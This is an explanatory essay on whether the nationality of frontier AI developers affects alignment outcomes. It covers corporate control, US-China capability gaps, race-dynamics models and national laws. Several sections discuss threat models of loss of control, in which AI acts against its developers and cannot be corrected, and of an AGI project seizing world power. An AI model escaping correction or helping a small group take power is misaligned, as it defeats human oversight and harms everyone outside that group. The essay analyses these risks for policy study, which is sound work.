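# Does the Nationality of a Frontier AI Developer Matter for Alignment Outcomes?

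## What a developer's nationality is, and what counts as a good outcome

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, and an influential argument in AI policy starts from that fact. One of these developers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. AGI would give the developer's country enormous power, so, according to this argument, it is important that the developer comes from the right country.

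This claim has a strong and a weak version, and people switch between them. In the strong version, the nationality of whoever builds AGI first determines whether the outcome is good. In the weak version, nationality only shifts the odds, perhaps by a lot, or perhaps by so little that the choice of company or the amount of testing matters more. A law that makes a chatbot avoid questions about its own government is decent evidence for the weak version but far from enough for the strong one, which requires nationality to outweigh all other factors combined. The difference matters in practice because someone who believes the strong version can justify almost any risk to win, while someone who believes the weak version has to weigh the downsides of racing.

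### The parts of a nationality

A developer's nationality is shorthand for several facts: where the company is registered, who owns it, where its executives work, where its staff live, where its data centres are, who supplies its chips, and who buys its product. Each fact gives some government a different kind of power over the company. Registration subjects it to a country's courts and company law, and ownership determines who can replace its directors. A government can also refuse visas to staff, cut off power to a data centre on its soil, block a shipment of chips, or cancel a contract. For OpenAI and Anthropic, most of these facts point to the United States, so "American" is usually an adequate description.

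Google DeepMind could be considered British or American, depending on the criterion. DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its core legal entity, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is still an English company. Companies House, the UK registrar, listed Google's American parent, Alphabet, as the controlling party until November 2019. It now lists DeepMind Holdings Limited, another English company, with a London address, so someone who checked only the public register might think the whole organisation was British. Alphabet did not sell DeepMind, however, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 list Alphabet as the ultimate controlling party, further up the chain of ownership.

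The rest of those accounts make DeepMind look more like a department than a company. Its revenue in 2024 was £1,325 million, which other Alphabet companies paid it for research. Other Alphabet companies also employ its staff, and Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially for at least a year. At the end of 2024 its tangible assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fittings. Its computer equipment had a book value of zero, so the machines that train its models must be on another company's books. One of its two directors gives Companies House an address in Dublin, and the other gives Google's address in New York.

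Executives have been moving the same way. In August 2026 Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the work, had moved there, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had shifted from running the laboratory to a strategic role as chairman. Observers disagree about why Hassabis stepped back (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Later that month, Google was reported to be moving a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, close to the company's lobbyists. Some insiders feared that the team would lose independence, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*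 (2026), but Google, as the parent company, could make the change anyway.

Google still calls London an important hub, and in November it announced a plan to buy another building there (Alessi, 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*). American rivals are arriving too, with Anthropic and OpenAI taking record amounts of office space (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). A growing share of the people who build American AI may therefore live under British law.

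A developer's *home state* can be defined as the country whose government has the most legal and practical power over it. For Google DeepMind, that is the United States. Britain has some power over the company, since its law binds the English company and the staff in London, but hosting a laboratory falls far short of controlling it. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in October 2026 that the UK needs its own AI because somebody could cut off the foreign systems it relies on. Britain would have less reason for this concern if hosting DeepMind gave it control over the company's systems.

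This ambiguity affects statistics on AI models by country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, labels DeepMind's early models Gopher and Chinchilla as British, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks first in the same dataset, as both British and American. Yet Epoch AI also writes that the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023. Both descriptions are defensible, because anyone who counts models by country has to choose which aspect of a developer's nationality to use.

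### Three questions inside "a good outcome"

"Goes well" is just as much of a bundle. At least three questions hide inside it:

1. Does the system reliably do what its developers intend, whoever they are? This is *technical alignment*.
2. What do they intend, and for whom? The aims and values that a developer tries to give its system are its *value target*.
3. Who can check the people in charge? This is accountability, and it covers the developer's executives as well as any officials who can direct them.

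If technical alignment fails badly enough, the result is *loss of control*, in which advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it. If accountability fails, the result may be *concentration of power*, in which a small group uses AI it controls to escape the usual checks. A perfectly obedient system makes this easier. A poor value target can do damage even if nobody intends harm, for instance if a system serves its paying customers well and ignores everyone else.

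The strong claim depends on the unstated assumption that someone has already solved technical alignment. If nobody can correct an AI, it does not serve the country it came from, and its developers' good intentions no longer matter much. For someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger, the developer's nationality is therefore mostly irrelevant, unless one country is much more likely than another to get the engineering right.

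Nationality matters least here. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco use the same basic training methods and read each other's papers. A developer's home government can still make a difference by requiring tests, funding safety research, or pushing developers to hurry. How developers in different countries score on safety is an empirical question.

A country can more easily influence the value target. Developers write down how they want a model to behave, and they do so under their own laws, in their own language and with their own customers in mind. Nationality most obviously affects accountability, because courts, elections, legislatures and a free press are mostly national institutions. But countries change, and the checks that matter are those still working when AGI arrives. People in different countries may also judge the same outcome differently. Someone in Kenya or Brazil can't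 vote in the United States or China, and an outcome accountable only to Americans might look to that person a lot like concentration of power.

### Four ways a home country could matter

*Law* is the most visible pathway. A home state can impose standing duties on every developer in its territory, such as handing over data, suppressing certain content, testing models before release, or reporting accidents. Depending on the statute, these duties can improve or worsen outcomes on all three questions.

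In the *trained values* pathway, a model picks up assumptions from the text it learns from and from the people who judge its answers, both of which differ between countries. This happens without any official asking for it, and it affects almost only the value target.

*State leverage* is the means a government uses to get a developer to do what it otherwise wouldn't, whether by law, contract, access or threat. Unlike with ordinary regulation, officials can aim it at one company and apply it in private. A developer that can't do without a single government customer is exposed to this pressure, even if it has written a good constitution for its model. The public is exposed too, because people can't easily check pressure they don't see.

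The last pathway is *rivalry*, which is a relation between countries more than a trait of any one country. A developer who believes that a foreign competitor is three months behind has a reason to cut a month of testing, and this holds whichever side is ahead. Rivalry therefore affects mainly technical alignment, by making developers hurry. The more firmly people believe the strong claim, the better their excuse for hurrying, but hurrying endangers the technical alignment that the claim needs in order to be true.

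### Where a country can enter the training process

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. A country influences the model at this stage, by accident as much as by design, through the languages in the collection and whatever censors have already removed from the web. *Post-training* shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward responses that people or other models rate highly, and train it on tasks. A company applies its written policy to the model at this stage, and a government could most easily impose its wishes here too. Developers can also put filters around the finished model without changing its weights.

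Many Chinese developers, and a few American ones, publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an *open-weight model*. One example is GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University started in Beijing in 2019. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model from a public sharing site and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can switch off such a copy or watch what its users do. The copy keeps whatever values training left in the weights, though a skilled user can change some of them; CAISI warns that users can strip out a model's refusals. So the developer's home state has no control over a copy run abroad, but any influence it had on the model's values can remain.

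### How far apart the countries are in late 2026

The leading models are American. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI and Google are close behind. The best Chinese models, from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are some months behind, though estimates of the gap vary by source.

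Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day on which a public proprietary model reached it. CAISI uses a more elaborate method borrowed from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. After fitting these values to real results, CAISI can find when American models reached the capability of a given Chinese model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects further estimates based on Epoch's own indices of general and cyber capability.

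| Date (2026) | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model (Z.ai's GLM-5.3) against closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro against public proprietary models, overall | 93 days |

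Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some unpublished ones, which are harder for a developer to train towards. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public competition mathematics, with 97% against 100% on one set, but scored 44% against 78% on CAISI's unpublished software test. CAISI is an agency of the US government, which is competing with China, so some suspicion is fair. But *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones.

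The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release on Raschka's measure. But when CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its ability to mount cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Chinese models don't consistently lag further in cyber, though. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in cyber, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

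The measured lag also depends on how an analyst handles release dates. Labs release models in jumps, so the analyst has to compare the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the one below it, or a smooth line through them all. scaling01 prefers the smooth line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Under Raschka's method, the lag also grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days.

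Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, and only indirectly compare China with the United States. Among open-weight models, China leads. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi. Epoch AI compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, in data through December 2025.

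Three to eight months is a fair range for the gap between released, general-purpose models in 2026. Nobody outside the labs can measure the gap between unreleased ones. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and those would be the models that matter in a race to AGI.

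## Theoretical arguments about which country builds the most advanced AI first

People who think a developer's nationality is decisive expect a short lead to matter more in AI than in most industries, where competitors soon sell something similar. They think the first developer to reach AGI could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one, and that whoever controls this developer would then have power over everyone else.

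### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2024 for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI, keep chips away from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that took its side. He gives the plan in most detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and most of the reasons for it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which came out a few months earlier. The argument has six premises:

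1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power. Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.
2. A lead can feed on itself, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.
3. AI removes an old limit on tyranny. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Armed drones wouldn't.
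4. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the most dangerous candidate, since China combines strong AI developers with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
5. Nobody can stop the technology. If the democracies paused, the autocracies would carry on.
6. Withholding chips would slow China down for a few years, and the democracies could spend that time building AI more carefully.

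Members of the coalition would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join, so membership would depend on how a government behaves, and a reformed China could in principle qualify.

The fifth premise now looks weaker. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. By September he was advocating "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

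Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more military version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to arrive soon after AGI because AI systems will take over AI research, a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. His analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20–30 year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000–50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting a country find its rival's missile submarines.

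Aschenbrenner thinks China could win the AI race because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. A dictator with superintelligence could then replace soldiers and police with machines that never mutiny, which would close off the usual ways dictatorships end. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

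A long lead also gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still win, but a two-month lead would leave it no margin. He expects any treaty signed during a close race to collapse, since a few months of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. He therefore thinks Washington should offer Beijing a deal once it is clear that America will win.

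By this standard, America lacks the lead the argument requires. The gap between released models in 2026 is roughly three to eight months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models could widen the gap to 12–24 months. But the same paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If China is that short of chips, the United States has less reason to hurry, so a lead large enough to make racing safe would also weaken the case for racing.

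Anthropic makes the weak version of the claim about nationality, writing that a good transition "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". Aschenbrenner comes close to the strong version when he warns that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, because it competes with the Chinese labs that it wants the government to restrict.

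Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner explains in much detail how a software project would end up running the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, gives the steps. If technical alignment works, somebody still has to decide what the AGI will obey, and by default this will be the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers, and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. That would make the project a de facto world government, because it alone could decide what happened next, including whether to hand power back.

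This depends on the explosion being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, which Forethought treats as one possibility among several. In another, progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors catch up, and existing governments cope well. A private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in charge, because its government has far more hard power and can step in. On this account, a company's nationality matters mainly because it determines which government can seize the company.

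If the first project might become a world government, Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies run it than a single country, so that the others could resist if one member turned authoritarian. It doesn't think including every country would add much. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. Fewer people outside the coalition will accept this argument, since it would leave about nine-tenths of humanity unrepresented. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

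### If nobody controls the system

These arguments all assume that somebody controls the AGI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, rejects that assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from the race to AGI, which he calls a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. They lose, he argues, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that a Western sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners.

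Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Out of self-interest, each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to wait to build AGI until they could quantify the risk and show that it was tiny, as jet engine makers must. Once the United States and China had both adopted such rules, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to follow.

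Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating applies to this plan too. Tegmark answers that a government that expects AGI to overthrow it has no reason to build it in secret. This prevents cheating only if both governments expect that outcome and each believes the other does too. Tegmark's argument also depends on his being right that it is highly unlikely anyone will find a reliable way to control AGI in time. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept the danger but expect to avoid it.

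One commenter on Tegmark's post suggested that the crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he would give permanent authoritarianism 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those estimates would accept much more technical risk to keep a dictatorship from winning than someone who reversed them.

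Arguing for a race may also help create one. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's account of national security performative, because treating AI as a contest between nations makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI. Telling the world that the winner will have complete dominance makes that more likely to happen.

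### Whether a Chinese-led future would be worse

Suppose instead that technical alignment succeeds, and that the AGI does what some government wants. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks what justifies the usual preference for the US government (USG) over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The post, written by a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. It is unclear what aligning an AGI with "democracy" or "Marxism with Chinese characteristics" would mean.

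Several of the replies are about institutions rather than values. America has courts, a free press and nonprofits that can obstruct a reckless project or a power grab. It also has a larger community of people than China who think about how superintelligent AI could go wrong, though how much this leads to safer products is a separate question. American voters get regular chances to change the country's direction. One commenter argues that the US could adopt generous redistribution fairly quickly if AGI upended ordinary people's finances, and that China might have no comparable opportunity before the future was settled.

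Other people in the same debate expect China to share the wealth better. They point out that American productivity has grown for decades while workers' wages have stagnated, and they fear that an American AGI would serve billionaires. The Chinese government has reined in its tycoons and promotes "common prosperity". But Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and has tended to revive the economy by investing in industry rather than giving people money. How either country distributes income today is weak evidence of how it would distribute far more.

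Democracies can also slide into autocracy, as Amodei admits. He ranks the CCP first among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. The usual safeguards work partly because a coup or mass repression needs the cooperation of many people. AI tools need very few operators, so a small group could get around the safeguards. Amodei thinks some of them are already eroding in some democracies. He therefore wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk surveillance. These proposals are sensible, but the argument for an American lead depends on somebody enacting them in time. Aschenbrenner's trust in error correction has the same weakness, since a leader with an obedient robot army could ignore the corrections.

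*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, argues that outsiders should judge a state by whether it is aggressive abroad, not by whether it is autocratic. It cites Amodei's concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China, and concludes that autocracy is an internal characteristic. It describes the American government as frightening by this standard, and accuses it of having just invaded one country while trying to starve another. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that China is harmless to other countries. Anthropic notes that the CCP hacks foreign companies and governments and exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. Either government might also become more aggressive than its record suggests if it gained a decisive military advantage.

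The entente looks different to someone in China. The CCP has presided over one of the fastest rises in living standards in history, and China has fought far fewer foreign wars than the United States since 1980. Amodei's coalition would keep advanced chips from China. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, American forces could destroy China's nuclear deterrent, and Washington would then offer terms. Chinese citizens can't vote in American elections, so the American government would be no more accountable to them than their own, which at least shares their language. The party's obsession with control is arguably even an advantage, because a regime that tolerates no rival centre of power has a strong reason to stop an AI from becoming one.

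The counter-arguments concern censorship, repression and lock-in. Censorship makes it harder for people inside or outside China to hear about a near-disaster in a laboratory. Commenters in the forum debate cite the suppression of information about the origins of COVID, although one replies that leading labs everywhere publish so little that they are equally opaque. Censorship also makes the party less likely to catch a rogue AI, because officials can act only on bad news that somebody dares to report. On repression, the commenters cite Xinjiang, where the state has built a police regime around the Uyghur minority, and Hong Kong, where it crushed the protest movement. The concern about lock-in is that people living under a regime with nothing left to fear would have no way to make it relax its control, though it might choose to.

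Lock-in is the most serious of these problems. China's success since the late 1970s came after Mao Zedong died and his successors abandoned many of his policies. An AI-enforced regime could prevent that kind of correction, perhaps permanently. So the best evidence for the Chinese system is also a reason not to make it permanent, and much the same argument could apply to the American system.

### How rivalry affects the care that developers take

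*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the risk of losing control as dependent on the competitors, rather than as the fixed property of the technology it has seemed to be so far. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum μ, that measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its victory leads to disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

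Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore lowers its safety to win whenever *es* is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*, so it can choose full safety only if Δ is at least *e*.

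More teams make things worse because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). For *e* no greater than μ, the average risk of disaster works out as

1 − [μ / (*e*(*n* + 1))] × [1 − (1 − *e*/μ)^(*n* + 1)].

With μ = 1, this gives:

| Enmity *e* | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
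|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, and the risk falls if skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. With μ = 4 and full enmity, it is 23% for two teams and 45% for five. The direction of the effect is still informative, because only the teams' opinion of each other changes between rows of the table, while the engineers and technology stay the same. Nationality plausibly raises enmity, since an American developer may mind losing to a Chinese one more than losing to another American one. Believing that a rival country's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe corresponds to *e* = 1.

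The number of teams depends on which ones have a real chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. In the 2016 model, weak projects do no harm, but only because every team weighs the danger. A weak team that could win by dropping its precautions would rather let the leader win than risk disaster. A team that dismissed the danger might drop its precautions and win, and in reality a losing project could also cause a disaster.

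Later models treat the race as unfolding over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes two firms that continually choose a speed between zero and the maximum. When the hazard is low, they race, and there is no equilibrium in which two firms with equal safety levels both slow down permanently. At intermediate hazards, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. A higher hazard, faster progress on safety, and more patience all favour slowing down. These results fit Tegmark's view better than that of Aschenbrenner, who expects any agreement to break down when the stakes are highest.

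*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. The intuition is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead will face the catastrophe either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision. The paper adds that actors will dismantle their safeguards when they see coming second as infinitely bad, a view that is roughly the same as the strong claim about nationality.

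Transparency has mixed effects. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work in which firms find it harder to sustain a joint slowdown when capabilities are hidden. It also describes a finding that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

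*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tests an idealised race, this time with human volunteers, and its main conclusion is that falling behind leads to unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the finding bears on the hope that a large American lead would make everyone safer, because such a lead would also mean that China had fallen far behind.

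### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how much extra danger a country should accept in order to win. It is illustrative, and its inputs are invented. Let *q* be country A's chance of being first, and *m* the chance of loss of control, which is worth 0. A controlled outcome is worth V_A if country A builds the AGI and V_B if country B does. The average value of a controlled outcome is then

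E = *q*V_A + (1 − *q*)V_B.

Racing adds Δ*q* to A's chance of winning and Δ*m* to the chance of loss of control. It pays when

(1 − *m* − Δ*m*) × Δ*q* × (V_A − V_B) > Δ*m* × E.

The left side is the benefit of shifting some probability from B to A, which counts only if people keep control. The right side is the value that the extra risk destroys, whoever wins. Take *q* = 0.7, *m* = 0.2, Δ*q* = 0.1 and V_A = 1. The largest tolerable Δ*m* then depends on how bad B's victory would be:

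| V_B | What it means | Largest tolerable Δ*m* |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | B's victory is worse than loss of control | about 17 percentage points |
| 0 | B's victory is as bad as loss of control | 10 points |
| 0.6 | B's victory is worth 60% as much as A's | about 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | B's victory is almost as good | about 0.8 points |

The top row applies to someone who fears permanent tyranny more than extinction, and much of the disagreement between Tegmark and the advocates of an entente is about which row is right. Moving from V_B = 0 to V_B = 0.9 cuts the tolerable risk by more than 90%, so the arguments about Xinjiang, inequality and lock-in have large practical consequences, even though nobody can use them to estimate V_B to one decimal place.

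V_B also corresponds to enmity in the race model, where *e* = 1 − V_B if A's victory is worth 1. People who put V_B at 0 will tolerate ten extra percentage points of risk, but if both sides place no value on the other's victory, the risk in the model rises by far more than that. With two teams, it is 67% at full enmity (*e* = 1) and 10% at *e* = 0.1.

The assumption that racing raises A's chances by ten points is generous. If it raises them by only two, the tolerable risk at V_B = 0 drops from 10 points to about 2. If B responds by racing just as hard, Δ*q* may be zero, in which case no added risk is worthwhile. B has a strong incentive to respond because it is behind and has less to lose. If B has a 30% chance of winning, a strategist there who considers A's victory worthless would accept up to 20 points of extra risk for the same ten-point gain.

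The calculation also assumes a single winner. A commenter in the forum debate thinks a more realistic choice is between China getting AGI 6–12 months after America and getting it 3–6 months after. If a lead that short isn't decisive, both countries end up with AGI, and finishing first is worth less than V_A − V_B.

So far *m* has been the same whoever wins. If the risk is *m*_A when A wins and *m*_B when B wins, and racing adds Δ*m* to both, the condition becomes

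Δ*q* × [(1 − *m*_A − Δ*m*)V_A − (1 − *m*_B − Δ*m*)V_B] > Δ*m* × E.

Nationality can now matter even to someone who likes both governments equally. If V_A and V_B are both 1, *m*_A is 0.2 and *m*_B is 0.4, country A can tolerate 2 points of extra risk purely because its developers are more careful. If V_B is 0.9, the same difference in care raises the limit from about 0.8 points to 2.7. Anthropic believes that American labs take more care than Chinese ones. If they do, the limit would be higher for the United States.

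But a difference in care can also count against A. If V_B is still 0.9 and *m*_A is still 0.2, but B's developers run a risk of only 0.1, then B's victory is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, and A's is worth 0.8. Someone who prefers A's government should still hope that B wins, and racing to beat B isn't worthwhile even if it adds no danger.

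## What the law lets governments demand of AI developers

A developer's caution protects people only if its home state leaves it free to be cautious. The United States, China and the European Union limit that freedom in different ways. China has rules specifically for generative AI that a company must satisfy before offering a product to the public. The EU also has a dedicated law, the AI Act of 2024, though nearly all the frontier developers it covers are foreign. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Its officials instead use statutes Congress passed for other purposes, such as keeping military technology away from rivals or supplying the army during the Korean War.

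On paper, the powers compare as follows:

| Can the state… | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| control what a model says? | Mostly no, because of the First Amendment, but agencies can set conditions on models they buy | Yes, through content rules and a test before launch | Only in part: no political line, but bans on some manipulation and illegal speech |
| block or delay a release? | No general power, but export controls can have the same effect | Yes, by withholding registration | Yes, within the EU |
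| compel access to data or models? | Yes for user data, often in secret; less clear for models | Yes, under very broad duties to assist | Yes, for regulators and prosecutors |
| commandeer production or exclude a supplier? | Yes to both, with disputed limits | Yes to both | Mostly a matter for member states |

### What a model may say

Only China requires chatbots to follow a political line. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to "uphold core socialist values". They also prohibit content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia.

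Engineers can't easily apply phrases that vague, so technical standards turn them into a test. Before launch, a provider submits 2,000 test questions. The model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

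The exam also covers discrimination, intellectual property and reliability, so part of it is ordinary consumer protection. But a refusal counts as a pass on a sensitive question, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. A developer can therefore train its model to avoid a whole subject and still pass.

The Interim Measures also require a provider that finds illegal content in its model's answers to stop the output, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. This gives the state a very direct legal way to influence the values a model is trained to have. The Measures don't apply to a model that isn't offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a separate version for users elsewhere, but this would cost more than training one version for everyone. CEIAS found official Chinese slogans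 even in answers about other countries.

In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from dictating what private speakers say, but whether it protects AI developers is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this goes. The government has more freedom when it buys models. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer that sells the same model to everybody might change it for all users to keep its federal customers. It could instead give up the federal contracts, whereas a Chinese developer that fails registration loses access to the whole domestic public.

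European law has no equivalent of the socialist values clause. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in seriously harmful ways. National laws also prohibit some speech that is legal in America, such as Holocaust denial in Germany. These rules restrict what a model can say, but none protects the government from criticism the way China's rules do.

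### Blocking a release

China's registration requirement works as a licence. A company that can't complete it can't lawfully launch a public chatbot, and officials can delay a launch by processing the registration slowly.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. An export control is a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign countries or, in some cases, to foreign nationals anywhere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register exports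 of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the government later made licences hard to get, it could slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad.

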